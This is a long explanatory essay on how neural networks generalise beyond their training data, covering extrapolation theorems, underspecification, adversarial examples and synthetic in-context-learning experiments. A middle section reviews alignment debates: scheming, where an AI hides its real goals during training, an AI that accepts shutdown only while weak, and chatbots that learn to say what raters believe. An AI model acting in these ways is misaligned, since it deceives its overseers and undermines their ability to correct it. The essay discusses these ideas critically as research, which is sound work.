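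These networks can therefore be right far from their data only if the true function is also close to a straight line along each ray. In the experiments, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Predictions for a linear function could go wrong if one input had the same value in all the training examples, or if some inputs were never negative. Xu and colleagues compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. More pictures of camels in deserts will not help, because the errors come from the missing combinations.

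A designer can get around the limit by building the non-linear part of a task into the network. Xu and colleagues' clearest example is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of points joined by links of given lengths. A classic algorithm, Bellman–Ford, does this by repeating one update,

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [ d(v) + w(v, u) ],

where d(u) is the shortest distance found so far from the start to point u and w(v, u) is the length of the link from v to u. The addition inside the brackets is linear, and the minimum is not. A graph neural network has a similar structure, because each point repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours. If the network combines the messages by taking their minimum, the trained part has to learn only the addition. Xu and colleagues found that this version handled graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths. The more common version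 adds the messages up, so the trained part has to imitate the minimum as well, and it extrapolated badly.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. In another experiment, a network had to predict the velocities of several bodies that attract each other by gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, it did poorly on masses and distances outside the training range. The researchers then added an input for each pair of bodies: the mass of one times the vector between them, divided by the cube of their distance. The network could in principle have computed this itself, but supplying it made the rest of the problem almost linear, and the errors outside the range fell. Both the built-in minimum and the extra inputs made less difference inside the training range than outside it, so a developer who looked only at an ordinary held-out test could easily have chosen the wrong design.

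### Networks that level off

The straight-line result does not hold for all networks. Many include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, and Transformers use it or a close variant throughout. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without the step, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Small real networks fitted to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola behaved similarly. Those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

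A bounded output is safer in, for example, a robot arm whose camera meets brighter light than it did in training. But a bounded function cannot follow a straight line indefinitely, so layer normalisation removes the one case in which Xu and colleagues could prove that a plain network stays accurate at any distance from the training data. The bound also depends on how training works, since Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the same examples equally well but give outputs of any size.

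As inputs become less familiar, the predictions of image and text networks often drift towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, using eight datasets, one of them text, and unfamiliar inputs such as noisy pictures or sketches in place of photographs. The constant was usually close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. The researchers trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

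This only appears to contradict Xu and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by "far". Xu and colleagues consider inputs along a ray, where the numbers grow without limit. A sketch or a rotated digit has pixel values in the usual range, and only their arrangement is unfamiliar.

The drift can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Declining is the best choice without seeing the input, so a network that falls back on its constant prediction when an input is unfamiliar will tend to decline. This caution is not generalisation, because the network has stopped using the input. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network.

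### How far success can extend

The 2021 result rules out the argument that a network must fail on an input because it lies outside the hull of the training data. It does not show whether a network will succeed at any particular task, because nearly all inputs lie outside the hull. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 1,000 numbers, is a point in a space of a million dimensions. A request to correct a typing error and an unsolved problem in mathematics would both almost certainly fall outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues call for new geometric definitions that track performance better.

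For small image classifiers, distance from the training data is a better guide than the hull, but an incomplete one. A plain ReLU network can be right about a linear function at any distance, yet wrong about a parabola just past its last example. Its accuracy out there depends on whether the true function continues the way the network does, which the data inside the hull cannot determine. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) proves for polynomials that infinitely many functions can agree arbitrarily closely inside the hull and differ outside it.

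For language models, it is unclear even which direction leads away from the training data. A user cannot make a token a thousand times larger, as they could a number, so unfamiliar prompts are mostly new arrangements of familiar tokens. The theorems about rays have little bearing on such inputs, and the experiments on hulls used only images and artificial data.

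## The view that models generalise in directions the data do not fix

The third view holds that a network can extend a pattern far beyond its training data, but that the pattern may not be the one its designers intended. Many functions fit the same data, and the training method determines which one the network learns.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and the correct label equals both. The examples are (1, 1) with label 1, (2, 2) with label 2, and so on. A linear model predicts

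f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

which for an example (t, t) comes to (w₁ + w₂)t. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore fits all the data perfectly, whether there are ten examples or ten million. For the new input (1, 0) the prediction is w₁, which can be any number at all.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, still returns a definite answer. It changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature, and since the two features are equal, both weights always change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stay equal and end at 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 for (1, 0). If they start at 3 and −1, they stay 4 apart and end at 2.5 and −1.5, so the model predicts 2.5.

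Even the choice of units can change the model's predictions. Suppose someone records the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, which makes its values ten times larger. Starting from zero, w₂ now grows ten times as fast as w₁, and training ends at w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. The prediction for an input with 1 in the first feature and 0 in the second drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, although changing the units adds no information about the labels. Adding one example that separates the features, such as (1, 0) with label 1, would remove the ambiguity, because only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would then fit.

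### How many directions stay free

To fit n training examples exactly, a linear model with p weights must satisfy n equations in p unknowns. If a solution exists, at least p − n independent directions in weight space remain free. When a vector v is at right angles to every training input, adding it to the weights changes no training prediction but changes the prediction for a new input x by v·x. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, there are at least 900 independent directions like this. The exact number is p minus the number of linearly independent training inputs, so a model with two weights still has one free direction after ten million examples with inputs of the form (t, t).

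The data fix the prediction for any new input that is a sum of multiples of training inputs. In the example above, the model gives the right answer for (500, 500), even though it lies far from the training points. If an input also has a part at right angles to all the training inputs, a model trained by gradient descent from zero weights ignores that part, because each step adds only multiples of training inputs to the weights. The input (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the model's prediction depends only on the first.

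The count p − n does not apply well to deep networks. Large language models usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so p − n is negative. Many changes to a network's parameters also leave its function unchanged, such as doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Very different functions can still fit the same data, which *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls underspecification.

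Real networks can easily learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test set right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though it passed close to many of these bad solutions. The data therefore allowed both outcomes, and the training method determined which one occurred.

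### Errors that random testing does not find

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues designed a task simple enough to show exactly what a network had failed to learn. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a random point lies on.

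A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres each point lay on, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere in whatever direction raised the loss, so the training distribution could have produced every point they tried. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the centre, well outside both spheres, to the inner sphere.

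A simpler network shows where such errors come from. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and answers "inner" if the result is below 1. To be right everywhere, it needs every coefficient α to lie between 0.59 (that is, 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points it too made no errors on 20 million new ones, but at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. The data fix the average and leave the individual coefficients loose, just as they fixed w₁ + w₂ but not w₁. A point lying along a single axis would expose a bad coefficient, but random sampling practically never produces one.

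More data solved the problem for this simpler network, whose coefficients were all in range after 50 million points. The training method also mattered. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell further but errors reappeared within 1,000 steps, because the loss measures confidence on typical points and rare mistakes barely affect it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that a different method gives a near-perfect classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data, even against deliberate attacks. Zack M. Davis remarks in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that a person would need even fewer examples, because anyone who measured the points would soon notice that each has length exactly 1 or 1.3.

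Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on these spheres any classifier with a small error rate μ must have errors close to most points. In d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With d = 500, an error rate of 1% allows a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows only about 0.23. Real images are less constrained. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors 1.3 away on average. The researchers could construct an imaginary set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. Geometry alone therefore does not explain why networks for real images make mistakes so close to images they get right.

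### Confident answers to noise

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied which of all possible pictures a network would confidently call a cat. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the probability passed 90%. For ordinary networks, the resulting pictures still looked like noise.

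They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread, using the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is 3,072 and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The researchers conclude that there are exponentially many pictures that the network confidently puts in a class and people would not.

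Pure noise has a ratio of 3,072, and samples that start as noise and change only a little will score nearly as high, so the figure of 3,060 is less surprising than it seems. The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People still see a cat in a photograph with a faint speckle in every pixel, so the set of pictures they would call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions. A second estimator, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave a smaller gap, at least 500 dimensions against about 20.

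But the main finding also holds for searches that do not start from noise. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) took random flat slices through the space of images, positioned using training images, and searched each slice for the image that the network gave the highest probability of belonging to a given class. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were typically enough to find high-probability images. Such thin slices would be very unlikely to hit a small region, so the paper estimates that the region of high-probability images for every class has more than 3,000 dimensions.

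The 2026 study compared 18 networks that sort the same ten kinds of photograph but respond to noise very differently. Those that best withstood small adversarial changes had participation ratios of around 250. In a few of their classes, the search that started from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and found that the set of images matching a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

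Noise has no correct label, so a network's confidence about it is a minor fault. Errors on altered photographs matter more. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes adversarial changes as largely perpendicular to the surface on which natural images lie. Natural images hardly vary in those directions, so the training data provide little information about what the network should do there.

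### Whether goals generalise as far as abilities

The same argument worries people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He thinks many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, because the same logic underlies them all, so training pulls a system towards general competence. But he calls what the system uses that competence for "a free parameter", and thinks nothing pulls it towards the designers' wishes with similar force.

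Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread people's genes. It gave people hunger and sexual desire, which spread their genes well enough in the environment of the time. People later became able to understand genetics and fly to the Moon, but they did not start caring about spreading their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar from an AI system that learns to accept being shut down while it is weak and later becomes able to act far outside its training conditions.

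Evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training. As Soares acknowledges, developers can inspect a model's results and add examples where it went wrong, while natural selection had no such step. His prediction is also hard to test in advance, which he calls inconvenient. He says that a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence against the prediction, and that most of the early evidence he would expect has already appeared.

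Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a more limited and more mathematical argument. They consider an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of a network's parameters by how well it fits the data. Suppose one solution is what the designers intended and another is simpler but fits slightly worse. With n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simpler one is roughly

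k·log n − g·n,

where g is the difference in average loss and k is the difference in complexity, measured by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. For small n the first term can win, and for large n the second always does. If g is 0.01 and k is 50, the learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 54,500 examples. If both solutions fit equally well, g is zero and only the first term remains. More data of the same kind then make the learner more confident in the simpler solution, whether or not it is the intended one.

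Real networks do not learn in exactly this way, though the paper cites work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that behaved similarly. During training, these models first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that fitted better but memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity helped in that case, so we need to know which solution is simpler before taking the formula as a reason to expect the bad one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that safety training may change a model only shallowly, since researchers have easily undone it by further fine-tuning.

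### What counting can show

Some people argue that AI is dangerous because bad solutions are so numerous that training will probably find one. Belrose and Pope criticise a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals during training so that it can pursue them later. According to this version, training is more likely to produce a schemer than a well-behaved system, because a system with almost any goal might scheme, while a well-behaved one needs a fairly specific goal.

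Belrose and Pope reject the step from "most solutions are bad" to "training will probably find a bad one". They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give nonsense on the other pairs, yet the trained network generalised. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than smaller ones. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises on its own in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

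This is a good objection to counting functions as if each were equally likely. But counting the programs that compute each function can favour simple functions, as the researcher Steven Byrnes points out in the comments on their essay. Suppose a program is a string of 100 bits. If a function needs only 20 of them, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ strings compute it. Only 2⁵⁰ strings compute a function that needs 50 bits, so the simpler function is about a billion times as common. Networks seem to be similar, in that many parameter settings compute the same simple function. Counting parameter settings can therefore predict that networks will learn addition, so the parody does not refute every argument from counting.

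The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities. The post's author replied that most possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a selection process can produce rare outcomes, and leaves open whether AI training does so for goals.

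### Whether the simplest fit is the intended one

The dispute returned in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to its companion website, an AI system might pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training". Critics answered that the result isn't random, because training is strongly biased towards simple functions. Chatbots can often follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training, which the critics said would be impossible without this bias. Defenders of the book replied that the simplest function that fits the data may not be the intended one.

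Both sides accept that the data alone do not determine which function a network learns, but they disagree about whether the inductive bias of training favours the one its designers intended. Appealing to simplicity cannot settle this in general, because what is simple for a network may look strange to a person. Davis describes a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered pictures until a network mislabelled them and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The new network did well on unaltered test pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the labels but that people do not notice. A network that relies on such patterns has learned something true about its data that its designers did not intend.

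A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues offers some evidence for each side. An agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had always agreed in training, like x₁ and x₂, and the agent had learned the unintended rule. But placing the coin randomly in only a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent learned none of the countless stranger rules that would also have fitted the new data.

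Adversarial training applies the same remedy to images by adding altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that odd errors of this kind would persist however much computing power developers used, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected larger networks and more data to remove them. Gaziv and colleagues searched for small changes that would fool adversarially trained networks, and found that these changes also altered what people reported seeing in the pictures, while random changes of the same size did not. Davis sees some support for Christiano in this result. But the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues sampled still failed on almost 30% of test pictures under attack.

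These remedies work only if someone knows which two rules coincide and can supply the right answer where they differ. This was easy with the coin, but it is much harder when a chatbot learns from human ratings, because "tell the truth" and "say what the raters believe" give the same answer to every question the raters judge correctly. The two rules differ only on questions the raters get wrong, and there the raters favour answers that match their beliefs.

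## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

Researchers who generate all the training examples themselves know exactly what a model has never seen, which outsiders cannot know about the leading language models. They can also change the data while keeping the model the same, and find out which changes make it generalise. However, the models in these experiments are small and the tasks are artificial.

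### Choosing between known families of functions

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence had the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ),

with a new function f every time. The model had to predict each value of f from the pairs before it. At test time it saw a few pairs from an unfamiliar function and predicted the next value, a stripped-down form of in-context learning. The model had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion sequences.

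The functions came from four families. A dense linear function multiplies each of 20 inputs by a random coefficient and adds up the results. A sparse linear function does the same, but only a few of its coefficients, usually two, are nonzero. The third family was small ReLU networks with random weights, and the fourth was sine waves of a single input with random amplitudes and frequencies. In the main runs, the researchers mixed two families in chosen proportions, drawing each sequence from just one family.

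Garg and colleagues had earlier shown that a transformer trained on one family of functions can predict new functions from that family about as well as the best statistical methods. With a mixture, the model also has to identify which family the examples come from. Sixteen examples can't determine the 20 coefficients of a dense function, but three exact examples are usually enough to determine a sparse function with only two nonzero coefficients, because there are only 190 possible pairs. A model that always fits a dense function therefore wastes most of its examples when the function is sparse, and one that always fits a sparse function makes large errors when the function is dense.

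The model trained on an equal mixture did about as well on each family as a specialist trained on that family alone. Yadlowsky and colleagues call this near-optimal model selection, and they also found it with a mixture of linear functions and ReLU networks. When they gave the mixed model functions with three to seven non-zero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists. This suggested that it might be able to blend what it had learned.

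One experiment tested whether a model trained on straight lines and sine waves could predict weighted sums of the two. The model predicted lines and waves well, but its predictions for the sums were erratic and bore little relation to the examples in the prompt. They were reasonable only when one part dominated the sum, so that the curve was nearly a line or nearly a wave. Every training sequence came from a pure line or a pure wave, so the sums lie outside the support of the training distribution.

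The researchers also tested frequencies that were possible in training but extremely rare. Training frequencies averaged 1, and the researchers estimate that only about 100 of the billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. (The distribution they describe gives closer to 20.) The model handled uncommon frequencies, but its predictions failed at these extremes. An input can therefore be possible under the training distribution but too rare for the model to have learned anything useful about it.

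### How the study was received

Yadlowsky and colleagues limited their conclusions to the settings they had tested. They reported "limited evidence" that their models could generalise beyond the training data, and suggested that in-context learning "may be more closely tied" to the coverage of those data than to a general ability built into transformers. They also tried to make their setup more like a real language model by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token. The loss hardly fell even after long training, so they could not tell whether a model that works with tokens fails in the same way.

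Business Insider was less careful, reporting that the race to build AGI "looks like it suffered a major blow" and that transformers are not so good at tasks that go "even remotely" beyond their training data. "Even remotely" is too strong, since the model handled uncommon frequencies and sums that were close to a line or a wave. The article did mention that the model was only of "GPT-2 scale", the paper's own description, but even the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has more than ten times as many parameters.

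Specialists disagreed about how to interpret the paper, though few found it surprising. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Business Insider that "we shouldn't get too crazy about imminent AGI at this point". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton welcomed the new scepticism about large language models but pointed out that the paper "isn't even about LLMs". Jim Fan of Nvidia wrote that everyone who studies machine learning learns that training data should cover the test distribution, and that language models work so well because their data cover almost every text task people care about.

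The transformer's failure is also unsurprising because even an ideal predictor, one that had learned the statistics of this training set perfectly, would assign zero probability to a sum of a line and a wave. It would therefore have no basis for predicting one. An earlier experiment had already found that transformers do not always stay this close to their training data.

### When memorising gives way to a general method

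In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used only linear functions. Each function, which they call a task, was a list of eight coefficients. They drew a fixed set of M tasks at random, varying M between experiments, and trained a transformer on up to 16 noisy examples from one task at a time. They then tested it on tasks outside the set.

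Two ideal predictors served as yardsticks. A memoriser knows the M training tasks and assumes that every prompt comes from one of them. Its estimate of the coefficients is the weighted average

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M,

where each weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. No predictor can have a lower average training loss. The other yardstick is ridge regression, which assumes only that the coefficients come from a normal distribution, and which is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

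A case with a single coefficient shows how the memoriser and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, and the new task has slope 5. After one example, x = 1 and y = 5, the memoriser gives slope 3 about e²⁴ times the weight of slope 1, so its estimate is 3, and further examples increase that ratio. Ridge regression divides the sum of x·y by the sum of x² plus σ². Its estimate is 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and 50/10.25, or about 4.9, after ten such examples.

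With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it began to outperform the memoriser on new ones, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks generally made the model more like the memoriser, but above it the extra sequences made the model more like ridge regression, even though the memoriser would have had a lower training loss. The training objective alone can't explain this, so the inductive bias of the network and its training must be part of the explanation.

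The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. If networks worked only where examples are dense, as Chollet argues, the threshold should have grown exponentially with the number of coefficients. In 32 dimensions, 2¹⁶ tasks are equivalent to a grid with only 1.4 points along each dimension. A model that makes near-optimal predictions after training on so few tasks is doing more than filling small gaps between neighbouring ones.

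All the new tasks in this experiment came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* describes a stricter test, in which the researchers withheld a whole region of tasks from training. Each task was a direction in ten dimensions, and the training set contained only directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. When that angle was about 120° or more, the model did nearly as well on directions close to the opposite of the fixed one as on the training directions. A model that had only memorised its training tasks could not do this, because it would always answer with a direction from the training region.

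The withheld region was smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one. With noisy examples the angle had to be about 135°, which covers over 99%. Still, some test tasks lay almost 60° from the nearest training task, and models trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of all directions, had some success outside their region.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in other artificial settings, including one in which the model predicts draws from urns of coloured balls. But however diverse the training tasks were, all the tasks that these models generalised to were of the same kind as those in training, unlike the sum of a line and a wave.

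### New combinations of familiar steps

Most tasks that people give a language model are new combinations of familiar parts. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such combinations when they use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Their artificial world, DataAlchemy, consists of strings of letters and two main operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem names two operations, and the model writes the result of each in turn.

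The models got every test string right on the pairs of operations used in training. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible ordered pairs and tested on the fourth, shifting the string twice. The models answered 0.01% of these problems correctly. They got the intermediate step right every time, but then continued as they would have in the most similar training problem. Given ABCD, for example, a model correctly writes BCDA but then changes the letters instead of shifting again, giving OPQN instead of CDAB. The few correct answers were accidental, because the two operations give the same result for strings like ANAN. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

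Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. A simpler explanation is that the data left the task ambiguous. In the three training pairs, a change of letters always came after an initial shift, so the rule "after a shift, change the letters" fits every training example just as well as the intended rule, "do what the problem names". The models had seen a huge number of strings but only three tasks, and the results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that such a model would memorise.

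In a harder test, the models trained only on changing the letters twice and had to shift twice. They scored zero, but nothing in their data defined a shift, so no learner could have done better. The researchers found that a tiny amount of fine-tuning on the missing combination, about one example in 6,700, quickly repaired the failure. They see this as a sign that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could also mean that a few examples were enough to rule out the wrong rule, as with the video-game agent and the coin.

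In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the data to see when models follow the rule instead of such shortcuts. Their models saw one example of a pattern, such as "cup, tree, tree", followed by the start of another, "dog, lamp". The right continuation is "lamp", because the pattern is ABB. If the example were "cup, tree, cup", the right continuation would be "dog". The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

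To create a shortcut, the researchers gave tokens fixed roles, so that "cup", for example, appeared only as an A and "tree" only as a B. The model could then identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it to the others. At test time the researchers swapped the roles, so the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed this test when every token had a fixed role in training. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed, even though the shortcut fitted all their training data, probably because memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them.

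Li and Webb also tested whether the networks represent each pattern independently of the particular tokens. They measured the average internal activity at the third token for each pattern, then replaced one average with the other while the model was running. If the representation is independent of the tokens, the model's answer should change to the one that fits the other pattern. With two patterns and no fixed roles, the answer changed in this way in 0% of cases for a vocabulary of 50, in 5% for 100 and in nearly all cases from 500 upwards. At a vocabulary of 100, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure from 5% to 95%.

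These figures were measured when each model had just mastered its task. When the researchers trained the small-vocabulary models for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply in those models too. The models first learned a shortcut and only much later learned the rule from the same data, so testing at a single point in training can give the wrong idea of what models learn from a dataset.

Architecture mattered much less than the data. A plain network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare tokens, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000. It took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb found a similar effect of vocabulary size in a second task, in which the model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall".

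In experiments on images, too, the variety of the training data mattered more than the quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar attributes. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to close the gap, but training on a wider range of combinations helped.

### New maps and longer routes

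A model may have learned the right rule and still fail when it has to apply the rule more times than in training. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated this failure from a failure to learn the rule by teaching transformers to find shortest routes on grid maps with some links blocked. The models first read random walks on all the maps to learn which points were neighbours. The researchers then fine-tuned them on shortest routes in one map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, the model had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) with no planning beforehand.

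On other maps, where it had never seen a shortest route, the model succeeded more than 90% of the time. It had seen random walks on these maps, so they were not completely new to it, but it had to combine its knowledge of one map with a skill it had practised only on another. The models of Zhao and colleagues, which failed to combine what they had learned, had practised on three pairs of operations, whereas this model had practised on routes between a great many pairs of points.

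Tong and colleagues also tested which kind of variety in the training data helped. With a small training set, one route for each of many pairs of points gave 94% success on new maps. A training set of the same size, with fewer pairs and 32 alternative routes for each, gave 82%. The share of the map's points that appeared in training mattered most. If that share was low, pairing the same points in more ways did not make up for it.

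The model did worse on routes longer than any in training, solving 77% of those with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40. To test whether this was because longer routes have more places to go wrong, the researchers cut each one into two halves, both of a length seen in training, and tested the halves separately. For routes of 31 to 40 steps, the model solved both halves 80% of the time, but in those cases it solved the whole route only 59% of the time. About 70% of its failures at this length were therefore on routes whose halves it could solve, so it usually failed because it could not keep applying the rule for long enough.

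Few remedies worked. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best ordinary fine-tuning. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest answer raised the success rate, but the rate still fell with length in the same way. Success at 30 steps rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 steps did little, and adding routes of 80 steps made performance worse. Including the 32- and 34-step routes puts the 30-step test inside the range of training lengths, so the improvement does not show that the model can go beyond that range.

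The models of Zhao and colleagues did even worse with length. Trained only on four-letter strings, they scored zero on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters so that the output had four. The route-finding models, whose training data did vary in length, got worse gradually. Results on length also vary by chance, since networks that differ only in the random seed used in training can differ greatly in how well they handle longer inputs.

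Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain when models fail. It bounds the loss on a test distribution by

training loss + 2BΔ + a small term for sampling error,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The theorem is correct but cannot do this job. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than the loss could ever be. This applies to the missing pair of operations, where models scored 0.01%, and equally to shortest routes on new maps, where they scored over 90%. A useful measure of distance has to depend on what the two tasks have in common, and an overlap of zero contains no information about that.

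### Measuring distance before the test

Voigt and colleagues tried to build better measures of distance for a task in which a model sees 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a formula that reproduces all of them. They listed about 7 million different formulas with up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. They measured both the semantic distance between two formulas, which compares the shapes of their curves, and the syntactic distance, which compares how the formulas are built.

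They first changed how often different kinds of formula appeared in training, without excluding any kind. One training set was spread evenly over the shapes of curves, another over the structures of formulas, and a third, which they call diverse, over groups of formulas that compute the same function. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved at the first attempt.

| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
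|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

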